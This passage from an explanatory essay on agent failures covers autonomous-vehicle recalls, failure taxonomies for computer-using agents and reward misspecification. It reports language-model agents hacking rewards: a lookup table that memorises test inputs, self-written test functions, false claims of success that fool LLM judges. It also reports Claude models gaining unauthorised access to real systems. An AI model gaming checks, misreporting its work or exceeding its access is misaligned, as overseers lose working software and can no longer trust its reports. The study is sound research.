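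The recall dealt only with how Cruise's cars behaved after a collision. Concern about the cars was broader, because NHTSA had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings.

Cruise paid for the reports, so they call for caution. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light. The findings about the misjudged collision and the faulty map are still credible because they count against the company, but the conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too deserves more suspicion.

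### Waymo and the repairs that may not have worked

In recent inquiries, officials have often examined whether a repair worked. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo had reported no collisions in its recall filing.

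These figures show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. For example, if there were 10 incidents in 1 million miles before a fix and 15 in 5 million miles afterwards, most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate fell from 10 to 3 per million miles. The number of reports could also rise because schools and police are paying more attention.

Waymo's cars also had trouble with temporary road closures. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

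Each recall identifies a dangerous behaviour that could result from failures at different points. A car may pass a school bus because its software fails to recognise the extended stop arm, or because it recognises the arm but applies the wrong rule. It may enter a closed ramp because it fails to detect the barriers, or because it relies on an old map instead of its sensor data. NHTSA's Tesla inquiry is more specific because it concerns the detection of poor visibility.

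Waymo could apply the substitution test to its recorded sensor data by labelling the stop arm correctly and checking whether the simulated car still drives past the bus.

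## Sorting the failures of language-model agents

Researchers who study language-model agents have thousands of recorded failures, whereas the investigators in Tempe and San Francisco each had one accident to explain. The researchers can also often restart a failed run from any step, so they can count how often each kind of error occurs. Their counts vary widely, partly because they define the errors differently.

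A computer-using agent is a language model that can interpret images and operate a computer. At each step it receives a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. It writes some reasoning and then an action, such as clicking at a pair of coordinates, typing a word or pressing a key. Some agents can also run commands. A separate program carries out the action and takes the next screenshot.

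### Tracing 204 failures to the first mistake

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 204 failed runs from OSWorld, a set of tasks in everyday programs such as spreadsheets, email and image editors. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 144 of the runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 produced 30 each. Annotators worked backwards from the final failure to the root cause, the earliest step that introduced a new error.

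In one run, the agent had to draw a line chart of monthly sales. At step 21 it wrote that the "Points and Lines" style was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The agent continued without changing the style, and the finished chart had points with no lines between them. The annotators therefore attributed the failure to the agent misreading the screen at step 21.

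| Category | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control | The agent chose or kept a wrong plan | 110 | 54% |
| Perception | It misunderstood what was on the screen | 36 | 18% |
| Grounding | It meant the right operation but used the wrong target or the wrong technique | 25 | 12% |
| Other | The task was impossible and the agent did not report this | 20 | 10% |
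| External | The computer, a tool or the test itself prevented success | 13 | 6% |

The largest category includes 23 runs in which the agent divided the task into the wrong steps, 21 in which it wasted steps, 18 in which it misjudged whether it had finished, and 11 in which it ignored an explicit requirement. In ten of the 13 external cases, the task or its scoring was ambiguous or wrong.

By the definitions used for the heater, the perception errors are policy faults. The screenshot of the chart menu was accurate, so the misreading happened inside the model. Most grounding errors are policy faults too, since the click lands at the coordinates the model gives. They count as actuator faults only if the chosen action is "click Save" and finding the coordinates is part of carrying it out. That division makes sense for an agent that leaves the coordinates to a separate program. The finer categories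 are still useful for choosing a repair. A sharper screenshot may help an agent that misreads small text, but it won't help one that forgets half of the instruction.

Two researchers labelled each run separately before discussing it. They agreed on the category in 94.6% of runs and on the exact step in 85.8%. However, both could see a language model's proposed diagnosis while labelling, which may have led them to the same answer.

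### Why the counts differ

Other researchers have found very different shares. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled failed runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined runs that five existing tests had scored as failures. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about single decisions, such as where to click next.

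| Researchers | Failures sorted | Planning, reasoning and checking | Perception, grounding and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 204 runs, one root cause each | 54% | 30% |
| Sun and colleagues | 579 runs, one or more causes each | 86% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 122 runs, one cause each | 75% | 14% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers about websites | – | 78% |

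The results depend heavily on how many causes an annotator can assign to each run. Suppose that the first mistake in 40 of 100 failed runs is a misread screen, and that in 30 of those the agent also plans badly later. In the other 60, bad planning comes first. Reasoning is then the root cause of 60 failures, but an annotator who tags every error will tag it in 90. The 86% and the 54% could therefore come from agents that behave in much the same way.

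The share of failures in each category also depends on where a study draws the boundaries. Dong and colleagues count planning errors (35%) separately from failures to check results (39%). The most common single pattern was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues count misjudged progress and misread results as reasoning errors. If the 25 runs with these errors had their own category, the share of reasoning errors would drop from 54% to 42%.

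Agreeing on the cause of a failure is hard even with shared definitions. Two language models independently labelled the runs for Dong and colleagues, and their agreement on the diagnosis was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent its own categories while going through failed runs in four different orders. No subcategory name appeared in more than one order. In the only order that covered all 144 runs, the model had created 40 subcategories by the end and was still adding more. Each set matched only 15% to 28% of the human subcategories. Some underlying patterns recurred under different names. Even so, a gap of a few percentage points between two studies means very little.

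The kind of task explains most of the contrast with the multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues adapted 1,000 of these questions from examples in 23 existing datasets, covering websites, games, robots, first-person videos and spatial planning, and chose hard ones with plausible wrong answers. The best of 22 models got 58.5% right. In the sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors that they analysed, 78% of the website errors were failures to locate the right element, and 71% of the game errors were misreadings of the picture. Gemini itself classified most of the errors, and people reviewed 100 of its labels.

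A model has little opportunity to plan badly when it answers a single question. In a long task, it can forget a requirement after 30 steps, stop too early or keep clicking a button that doesn't work. A missed click, by contrast, often does no lasting harm because the next screenshot shows that nothing has changed. An agent that misses 2% of its clicks will miss an average of one in a 50-click task, but the task fails only if the agent doesn't notice.

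The model matters as well. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) ran something close to a substitution test. They gave agents correct plans based on experts' annotations, measured how well the agents carried them out on live websites, and concluded that execution was the main bottleneck. The main model they tested, GPT-5-nano, left out only 4% of the human steps when it wrote its own plans in ordinary language. GPT-5-nano is small and cheap, and it read the page's text rather than screenshots, so its difficulties did not come from misreading images.

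Weak agents also fail too early to reveal their later weaknesses. If an agent can't open a data file, for example, we can't see whether it would choose the right statistical test. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) contains 275 data-science tasks that require several programs, such as a browser, a code editor and a database. Claude 4.6 Sonnet completed 56.7% of them, and every open-source agent completed less than 1%. The open-source agents often failed at operating the computer, coordinating its tools and reasoning over many steps.

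The counts suggest that capable agents fail at long desktop tasks mainly because they plan and check poorly, while precise pointing and basic operation are still the main problems for weaker agents and in some single decisions. The evidence on capable agents comes largely from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which several newer models have since surpassed, so the mix of failures may already have changed.

### Does a diagnosis help?

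Zhang and colleagues built an automatic debugger to do the annotators' work. A language model picks steps from a failed run, compares the screenshots before and after each one, and works backwards to the root cause. It then records the cause, the evidence and what the agent should have done instead.

The debugger's diagnoses were often wrong. When it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to examine Claude's 144 failed runs, it named the right category in 53.5% of cases, compared with 52.8% for always answering "reasoning". It found the exact step in 29.2% of cases, compared with 20.8% when Gemini read the whole run in one pass. It found both the right step and the right subcategory in 19.4%.

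To see whether such diagnoses were useful anyway, the researchers restored the computer to its state just before the mistake and let Claude continue:

| Guidance | Tasks completed | Runs with the original error fixed | Of these, runs with a new critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 31 | 20 |
| Claude's own diagnosis | 15.3% | 36 | 22 |
| Automatic diagnosis | 28.5% | 65 | 40 |
| Automatic diagnosis with notes on similar failures | 29.9% | 67 | 43 |
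| Human diagnosis | 31.9% | 75 | 46 |

A second try without guidance completed 20 of the 144 tasks, and the full method completed 43. The automatic diagnosis did almost as well as the human one, which is surprising given how often it identified the wrong step. A rough hint may be enough, since the debugger came within two steps of the root cause in 48% of cases.

Better perception may also explain part of the doubling in success in the guided reruns. After every action in these reruns, additional programs described the screen, read its text and predicted where the agent should click. The reruns without a diagnosis and those with Claude's own diagnosis had no such help. Reruns with these programs but no diagnosis would show whether the programs contributed to the gain. The full method also restarted from the step that human annotators had identified, so the 28.5% is a better estimate of what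 automatic diagnosis can do alone.

Fixing the original error often led to a new one, as is to be expected in long tasks. If a task has four stages and the agent gets each right 70% of the time, it completes all four 24% of the time. Perfecting one stage raises this only to 34%. Counting root causes shows where runs first go wrong, but not how many other weaknesses the agent would have run into later.

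The counts of new errors are rough, however. With the full method, 43 runs succeeded, but only 24 had the original error fixed and no new critical one. At least 19 successful runs therefore contained an error labelled critical, so in each case either the agent recovered from the error or the label was wrong.

### Judges that believe the agent

All these ways of sorting failures treat the instruction as correct, so none has a separate category for a wrong objective. An agent that follows a badly worded instruction exactly counts as a success, even if the user wanted something else.

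The verdicts can also be wrong. Of the 150 recorded failures that Dong and colleagues audited, 23 should not have counted against the agent. In 16, the scoring script rejected a valid result, and in seven the task was impossible. One impossible task was to give the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often scripts accept incorrect results.

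Each task needs its own scoring script, so developers increasingly use language models as judges instead. Sun and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,019 runs that people had labelled. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%.

The judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. In two-thirds of all errors, they accepted an unfinished task. On 284 especially hard runs, many of which ended with a false claim of success, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, the same accuracy as rejecting every run.

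The judges relied more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts. Selecting different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than change when the judges evaluate the same run again. An agent like Gemini CLI, which mistook failed file moves for successes, would unintentionally give such a judge a misleading account. Adding judges barely helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point better than the best judge alone.

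This matters most when the verdict serves as a reward in training. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and that judges make errors at the rates Sun and colleagues measured on the full set of runs:

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among rewarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 100 | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100 | 483 | 83% |

These errors depend on how the agent describes its work. When an agent can't finish a task, admitting it earns nothing, while confidently claiming success sometimes earns a reward. Training can then make false claims more common, as it did with the simulated travel agent that pretended to have booked a trip. Random errors would mainly slow training down, because a real success would still earn a reward far more often than a failure. The judge makes an error of perception when it fails to see that a task is unfinished.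 For the agent in training, that error is part of the stated objective *R*, which now also rewards work that only looks finished.

Better judges are expensive. A modest training run needs about 51,000 verdicts, which would cost roughly $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small judge that could produce them for about $68. They trained it on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, then trained it further on false successes. The share of hard failures it caught rose from 14% to 58%, but the share of hard successes it accepted fell from 98% to 66%. Much of the improvement therefore came from greater strictness, though balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, also rose from 56% to 62%.

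### Sorting by repetition

Another way to sort failures avoids the need to interpret each run. Researchers can give an agent the same task many times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this approach to ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They split the error into two parts:

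error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the target. Variance measures how much the results spread around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Three heaters with a target of 20 degrees illustrate the split, using squared errors on two equally cold days:

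| Heater | Temperatures | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always too warm | 22 and 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Erratic | 18 and 22 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Too warm and erratic | 20 and 24 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Averaging reduces variance but not bias, as with the aircraft sensors. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by combining answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers combined, while the bias didn't change. Averaging is much less useful for an agent that deletes files, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

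The main tests covered multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which usually gave at least 30 answers to each question. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Yet giving the models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4. Models may therefore reason longer on some attempts partly because they have lost their way.

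The effect of model size was less uniform. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance.

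Incoherence can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because the tests had well-defined right answers, and they believe the training objectives fitted these tasks well. They warn that under a badly specified objective, consistent error could come to make up most of the error as models improve. The results therefore can't show how often developers will train models on the wrong objective, as OpenAI did when its training rewarded flattery.

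The measure also has an awkward property when an outcome is simply pass or fail. Suppose an agent fails a fraction *p* of its attempts at one task, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0. Then bias² is *p*², variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* = 1 − *p*.

A rare failure gets a high incoherence score whatever its cause. An agent that cheats in 10% of its attempts and otherwise passes has an incoherence of 90%, even if it cheats for the same reason every time. This affects the programming results, for which Hägele and colleagues recorded whether the code passed each of a series of automatic tests. The effect can't fully explain the difference between longer and shorter runs, since their average scores were similar, but it is a reason not to conclude from high incoherence that an agent has no goal.

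Low incoherence can also have more than one cause. The heater that always reaches 22 degrees may have a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low, or its designers may have set the target at 22. Either way, it has a bias of 2 degrees and no variance. Similarly, an agent that misreads "Points Only" every time will produce the same wrong chart as an agent whose instructions ask for points only. Someone could tell the two agents apart by giving each an accurate written description of the menu. The agent that misreads the screen should then draw the lines, while the one with the wrong instructions still won't.

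## What better parts do when the objective is wrong

An agent whose instructions ask for the wrong chart will draw the wrong chart however well it reads the menu. Sometimes a better part makes the outcome worse, because the faulty part was limiting the harm from the wrong objective. Suppose the heater whose only objective is a low fuel bill has a valve that never closes fully. The valve always lets two units of heat through, which keeps the room at 4 degrees. If a technician repairs it, the heater can shut off the heat completely, and the room falls to 0.

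In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether this also happens with learned policies. They trained agents on flawed rewards, improved the agents' policies, actuators and sensors, and measured the effect on the outcome the designers wanted.

### Nine flawed rewards

The agents worked in four simulations. In the first, they controlled the acceleration of self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, they decided each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, they gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, they flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

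For each simulation, Pan and colleagues defined a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and one or more proxy rewards that differ from it. They trained the agents only on a proxy. In the main experiment, they repeated the training with increasingly large neural networks. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as the network grows |
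|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
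| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of financial cost | Gradual fall |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Proxies with the right terms but the wrong weights did harm in only one case out of four, compared with four out of five for proxies that measured something different from the true reward or measured it in only one place. That suggests designers should worry more about what a reward measures than about its exact weights, though nine cases are too few to be sure. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong.

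### A car that never joins the motorway

In the clearest case, a self-driving car has to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the motorway. Larger ones learned to leave the car stopped on the slip road, which avoided slowing the others.

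An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is waiting to join, each with 5 kilometres to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres a second, but if it stays put, the other nine can travel at 25.

| Car on the slip road | Average speed | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 20 metres a second | 250 seconds |
| Waits for an hour | 22.5 metres a second while it waits | 560 seconds |

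The stopped car lowers the average speed only by its own share, and the other cars' gain in speed outweighs that loss. But its delay has no limit, so it can add any amount to the average journey time.

Checking how closely a proxy tracks the true reward would catch only some such proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked. It was negative only for the speed proxy for merging, so the check would have caught that one. In other cases the correlation was positive, but the true reward still dropped as networks grew. Only a very high correlation was reassuring. The correlation was also somewhat lower for fully trained policies than at the start of training, so a check on early behaviour would have looked too favourable.

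The abrupt falls are hard to foresee from smaller networks, which had all behaved acceptably. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a fairly small one. They reported three such detectors in detail, on five tasks. A detector's score here is how often it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, although the best scores were close to 90%.

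### Better control, better sensing and more training

Network size is only one way to improve an agent. Pan and colleagues also checked three others, each in a single simulation:

- **Training time, in Riverraid.** The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued, while the proxy reward kept rising.
- **Precision of action, in traffic.** The researchers rounded the chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the true reward fell and the proxy reward stayed about the same.
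- **Quality of observation, in the epidemic.** More random testing gave the agent a better picture of infections. The proxy reward hardly changed and the true reward fell slightly.

The training-time result is the only one of these in which the agent gained proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. Larger networks did no harm in Riverraid with the same kind of flaw, so different improvements can have different effects. The evidence on sensing is weak because the effect was small and came from one simulation. It is reasonable to conclude that better observations did nothing to correct the objective, but not that they made the agent much more dangerous.

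In one of the harmless cases, the designers wanted a high game score but rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and picked up points at checkpoints, so the true reward also rose. Some agents found a worse solution to the same proxy, using a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so they survived without shooting or playing.

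Whether an outcome counts as a failure also depends on which reward we call true. In the epidemic example, larger networks tightened the rules earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward penalizes the political damage from imposing rules while hospitals look quiet. Many public-health officials would accept that damage to get these results.

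The diabetes case is similar. Larger networks gave more insulin and prevented more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true reward measured the expected cost to a patient short of money. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks used more than that for each visit they prevented. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the "flawed" objective. The traffic cases are more convincing examples of a wrong objective, because hardly anyone wants a car to sit on a slip road to raise the average speed.

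### Do stronger language models cheat more?

Pan and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more pronounced as agents grew more capable. Some recent results for language models support this prediction, and others count against it.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports the prediction. After reinforcement learning in an exploitable environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated at a rate of 8%, while models from three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters cheated at rates of 45% to 50%.

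Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend among coding agents. They set 30 programming tasks, from a small tool that reads data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining tables in a database, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. The measure of reward hacking was

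gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, had smaller gaps, but even the best had one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three search methods the researchers tried.

A gap can come from cheating or from an honest mistake. One agent clearly exploited the tests by writing a 2,900-line lookup table that memorised the test inputs, instead of building the compiler it was supposed to build. But an agent that makes an honest mistake when combining two features gets the same kind of gap. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps because they program better, not because they are less inclined to exploit tests. Either way, the software is worse than it looks to someone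 relying on the visible tests.

Longer tasks had larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks also had large gaps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise reports that cheating increased with difficulty for most of the five models tested in text-based games. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

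These results fit together if agents cheat mainly when they cannot do the task properly. A stronger agent is better at finding exploits but needs them less often. The following invented rates assume that an agent tries to solve the task first and looks for an exploit only if it fails:

| Agent | Tasks solved properly | Exploits found when stuck | Tasks on which it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 8% |
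| Average | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Strong, on harder tasks | 50% | 90% | 45% |

On a fixed set of tasks, cheating first rises as agents become more capable, then falls. It rises again when people give the strong agents harder tasks, as they usually do.

The example also assumes that cheating scores no higher than solving the task. That was true of the visible tests in *SpecBench*, since a proper program could pass them all, but not of the motorway, where stopping the car earned a higher speed score than any merge. An agent that maximises such a reward will choose the exploit even if it could do the task perfectly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* concludes that such failures follow from the structure of the problem whenever a capable model optimises a proxy. This conclusion is most convincing for rewards like the one in the tomato garden, where the bucket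 earns more than any amount of watering.

Training also affects how often models cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit and completed more than 86% of their tasks. GPT-4o used exploits 0.9% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. These models differ in much more than size, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, draws no general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models.

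*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most extensive data on training, covering 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the runs used programming problems with a loophole. The prompt said that a function called run_tests would check the model's solution but did not supply the function, so the model could write its own. Code that ran earned 3.5 points whether it passed the real tests or only the model's own.

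Deng and colleagues measured the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers exploited the loophole. The amount of cheating before training did not determine when this happened, and some models that initially cheated more took longer to reach that point. Starting with easy problems tended to make it happen sooner, perhaps because the hard problems at the end left few correct answers to compete with the cheats.

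More attempts at each problem could also make the takeover happen sooner. Suppose a model finds the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and each training step covers 16 problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of finding it at least once in a step is about 23%. With 64 attempts, it is about 64%. Once the exploit appears, training makes it more common. However, extra attempts also help a model find correct solutions.

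In these experiments, whether stronger models cheat more or less depends on how hard the tasks are, how much more reward the exploit gives than honest work, and whether training finds the exploit.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

When a model has an aim its developers did not intend, a lack of capability can limit the damage it does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment, run by another company, had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security, but it also identified motivated reasoning in the models and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with the same willingness but less skill at hacking would not have gained access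 to those systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

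This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it concerns catastrophes, not everyday reward hacking.

If the judgement is right, improving the models removes the main protection, as repairing the valve did in the fuel-saving heater. The change could also come quickly. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, as they did in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

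### How much can each kind of error cost?

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that a wrong objective is always the worst fault an agent can have. It calculates the most an agent can lose if its objective, its beliefs or its choices are slightly wrong.

In their model, the agent earns between 0 and 1 point of utility at each step, for ever. It values later points less, multiplying their value by a discount factor *γ* for each step of delay. If *γ* = 0.99, the most it can earn is

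1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

The table shows the worst case for an error of 0.01 of each kind:

| Error | What the 0.01 measures | Limit on the loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | Points at each step | 2 |
| Wrong model of the world | Probability of the next observation | About 99.5 |
| Imperfect choice, agent cannot modify itself | Total value of the future | 0.01 |
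| Imperfect choice, agent can modify itself | Total value of the future, as judged at the start | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 917 steps |

**Wrong utility.** If every score can be off by *ε*, the agent may rate a bad option *ε* too high and a good one *ε* too low. It can then lose 2*ε* at each step, or in total

2*ε* ÷ (1 − *γ*) = 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2.

**Wrong model.** The formula for the limit is

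2 ÷ (1 − *γ*) − 2 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*)) = 200 − 100.5 = 99.5.

The true worst case may be as low as half that limit. But Tětek and colleagues construct an example in which the agent loses about two-thirds of the maximum. The agent earns a point at each step until something goes wrong, and nothing afterwards. A safe action never goes wrong, while a risky one goes wrong 2% of the time. The agent thinks that both go wrong 1% of the time, so it has no reason to avoid the risky one. Its estimate for each action is off by only one percentage point, but if it keeps choosing the risky one, it stops earning points after 50 steps on average.

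The loss is so large because the damage is permanent. If each action affected only the next observation and that step's points, the same error in the probabilities would reduce the score by at most 0.02 points a step, or 2 in total, the same as the wrong utility function does.

**Imperfect choice.** Here the agent has the right objective and beliefs, but its decisions can cost up to 0.01 of the total value of its future. If it cannot change its own policy, the loss stays that small. If it can, it may adopt a policy that works well for a long time and then fails completely. Seen from the start, a loss of 100 that begins 917 steps later is worth only

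100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷ ≈ 0.01,

which is within the permitted error. The limit on the loss, measured at step *t*, is *ε* ÷ *γ*ᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 100:

| Step | 1 | 101 | 301 | 501 | 701 | 901 | 918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss from then on | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 11 | 85 | 100 |

An agent that chooses perfectly doesn't have this problem, even if its utility function or its model of the world is slightly wrong. It judges every possible change by its present objective, so it has no reason to accept one it expects to make things worse.

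This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to deteriorate so badly. They assume the agent can rewrite itself without restriction and that no person corrects it. The result also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent's discounting implies. That is often the case, because designers may use discounting just to make the calculation manageable.

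The three errors of 0.01 are in different units, so the table does not rank them by importance. An error of 0.01 points a step is small compared with the one point available, but it adds up to 1 over the whole future. For imperfect choice, 0.01 is already the total over the whole future. If we allow the imperfect chooser a total loss of 2, the same as for the wrong utility function, it can reach the maximum loss after about 390 steps instead of 917. We can't convert an error of 0.01 in a probability into points without knowing what happens if the unlikely event occurs.

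A small error in the objective is therefore not always the worst fault. A robot that slightly overvalues speed may do less harm than one that has exactly the right objective but underestimates the chance of falling down a lift shaft.

But objective errors are often not small in the sense the formula requires. For a wrong utility function, *ε* is the *largest* gap between the stated and intended scores in any situation the agent could encounter. Average speed and journey time may agree well in ordinary traffic but differ enormously when a car is stuck on a slip road. If the gap can reach 0.5 points a step, the formula allows a loss of 100, the entire available score.

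Tětek and colleagues show that when an agent has several errors at once, its total loss is no greater than the sum of the limits on the loss from each error. Reducing any one error therefore improves the guarantee, but it may not improve the actual result, because an agent with a wrong objective may be too clumsy to come near its worst case. In the traffic simulation, for example, the smaller networks still merged onto the motorway.

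## How the remedies differ

An agent with an excellent sensor, motor and policy can still do harm if its objective is wrong. Each failure point has its own signs and its own remedy, and no remedy covers everything:

| Failure point | Sign | Test | Remedy | What the remedy cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The agent responds sensibly to a situation that does not exist | Compare the reading with an independent instrument | More sensors of different kinds, with voting | Catch an error that all the sensors share |
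| Acting | The result differs from the command | Measure what the actuator did | Feedback, a model of the actuator, or a check after each action | Undo damage that is already permanent |
| Policy | The agent does well in familiar situations and badly in others | See whether an expert with the same observations scores higher on *R* | Train on the situations the policy gets itself into, as DAgger does | Cover situations that nobody has found |
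| Objective | The score is high but people dislike the outcome | Judge the outcome by a measure the agent was not trained on | Correct the reward and retrain | Add something the designers have not thought of |

Developers can usually find faults in sensing, acting and learning by watching the agent's score on its stated objective *R*. That does not work for a wrong objective, or for a sensing fault that also distorts the score, as the bucket did in the tomato garden.

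### Blind spots and slips

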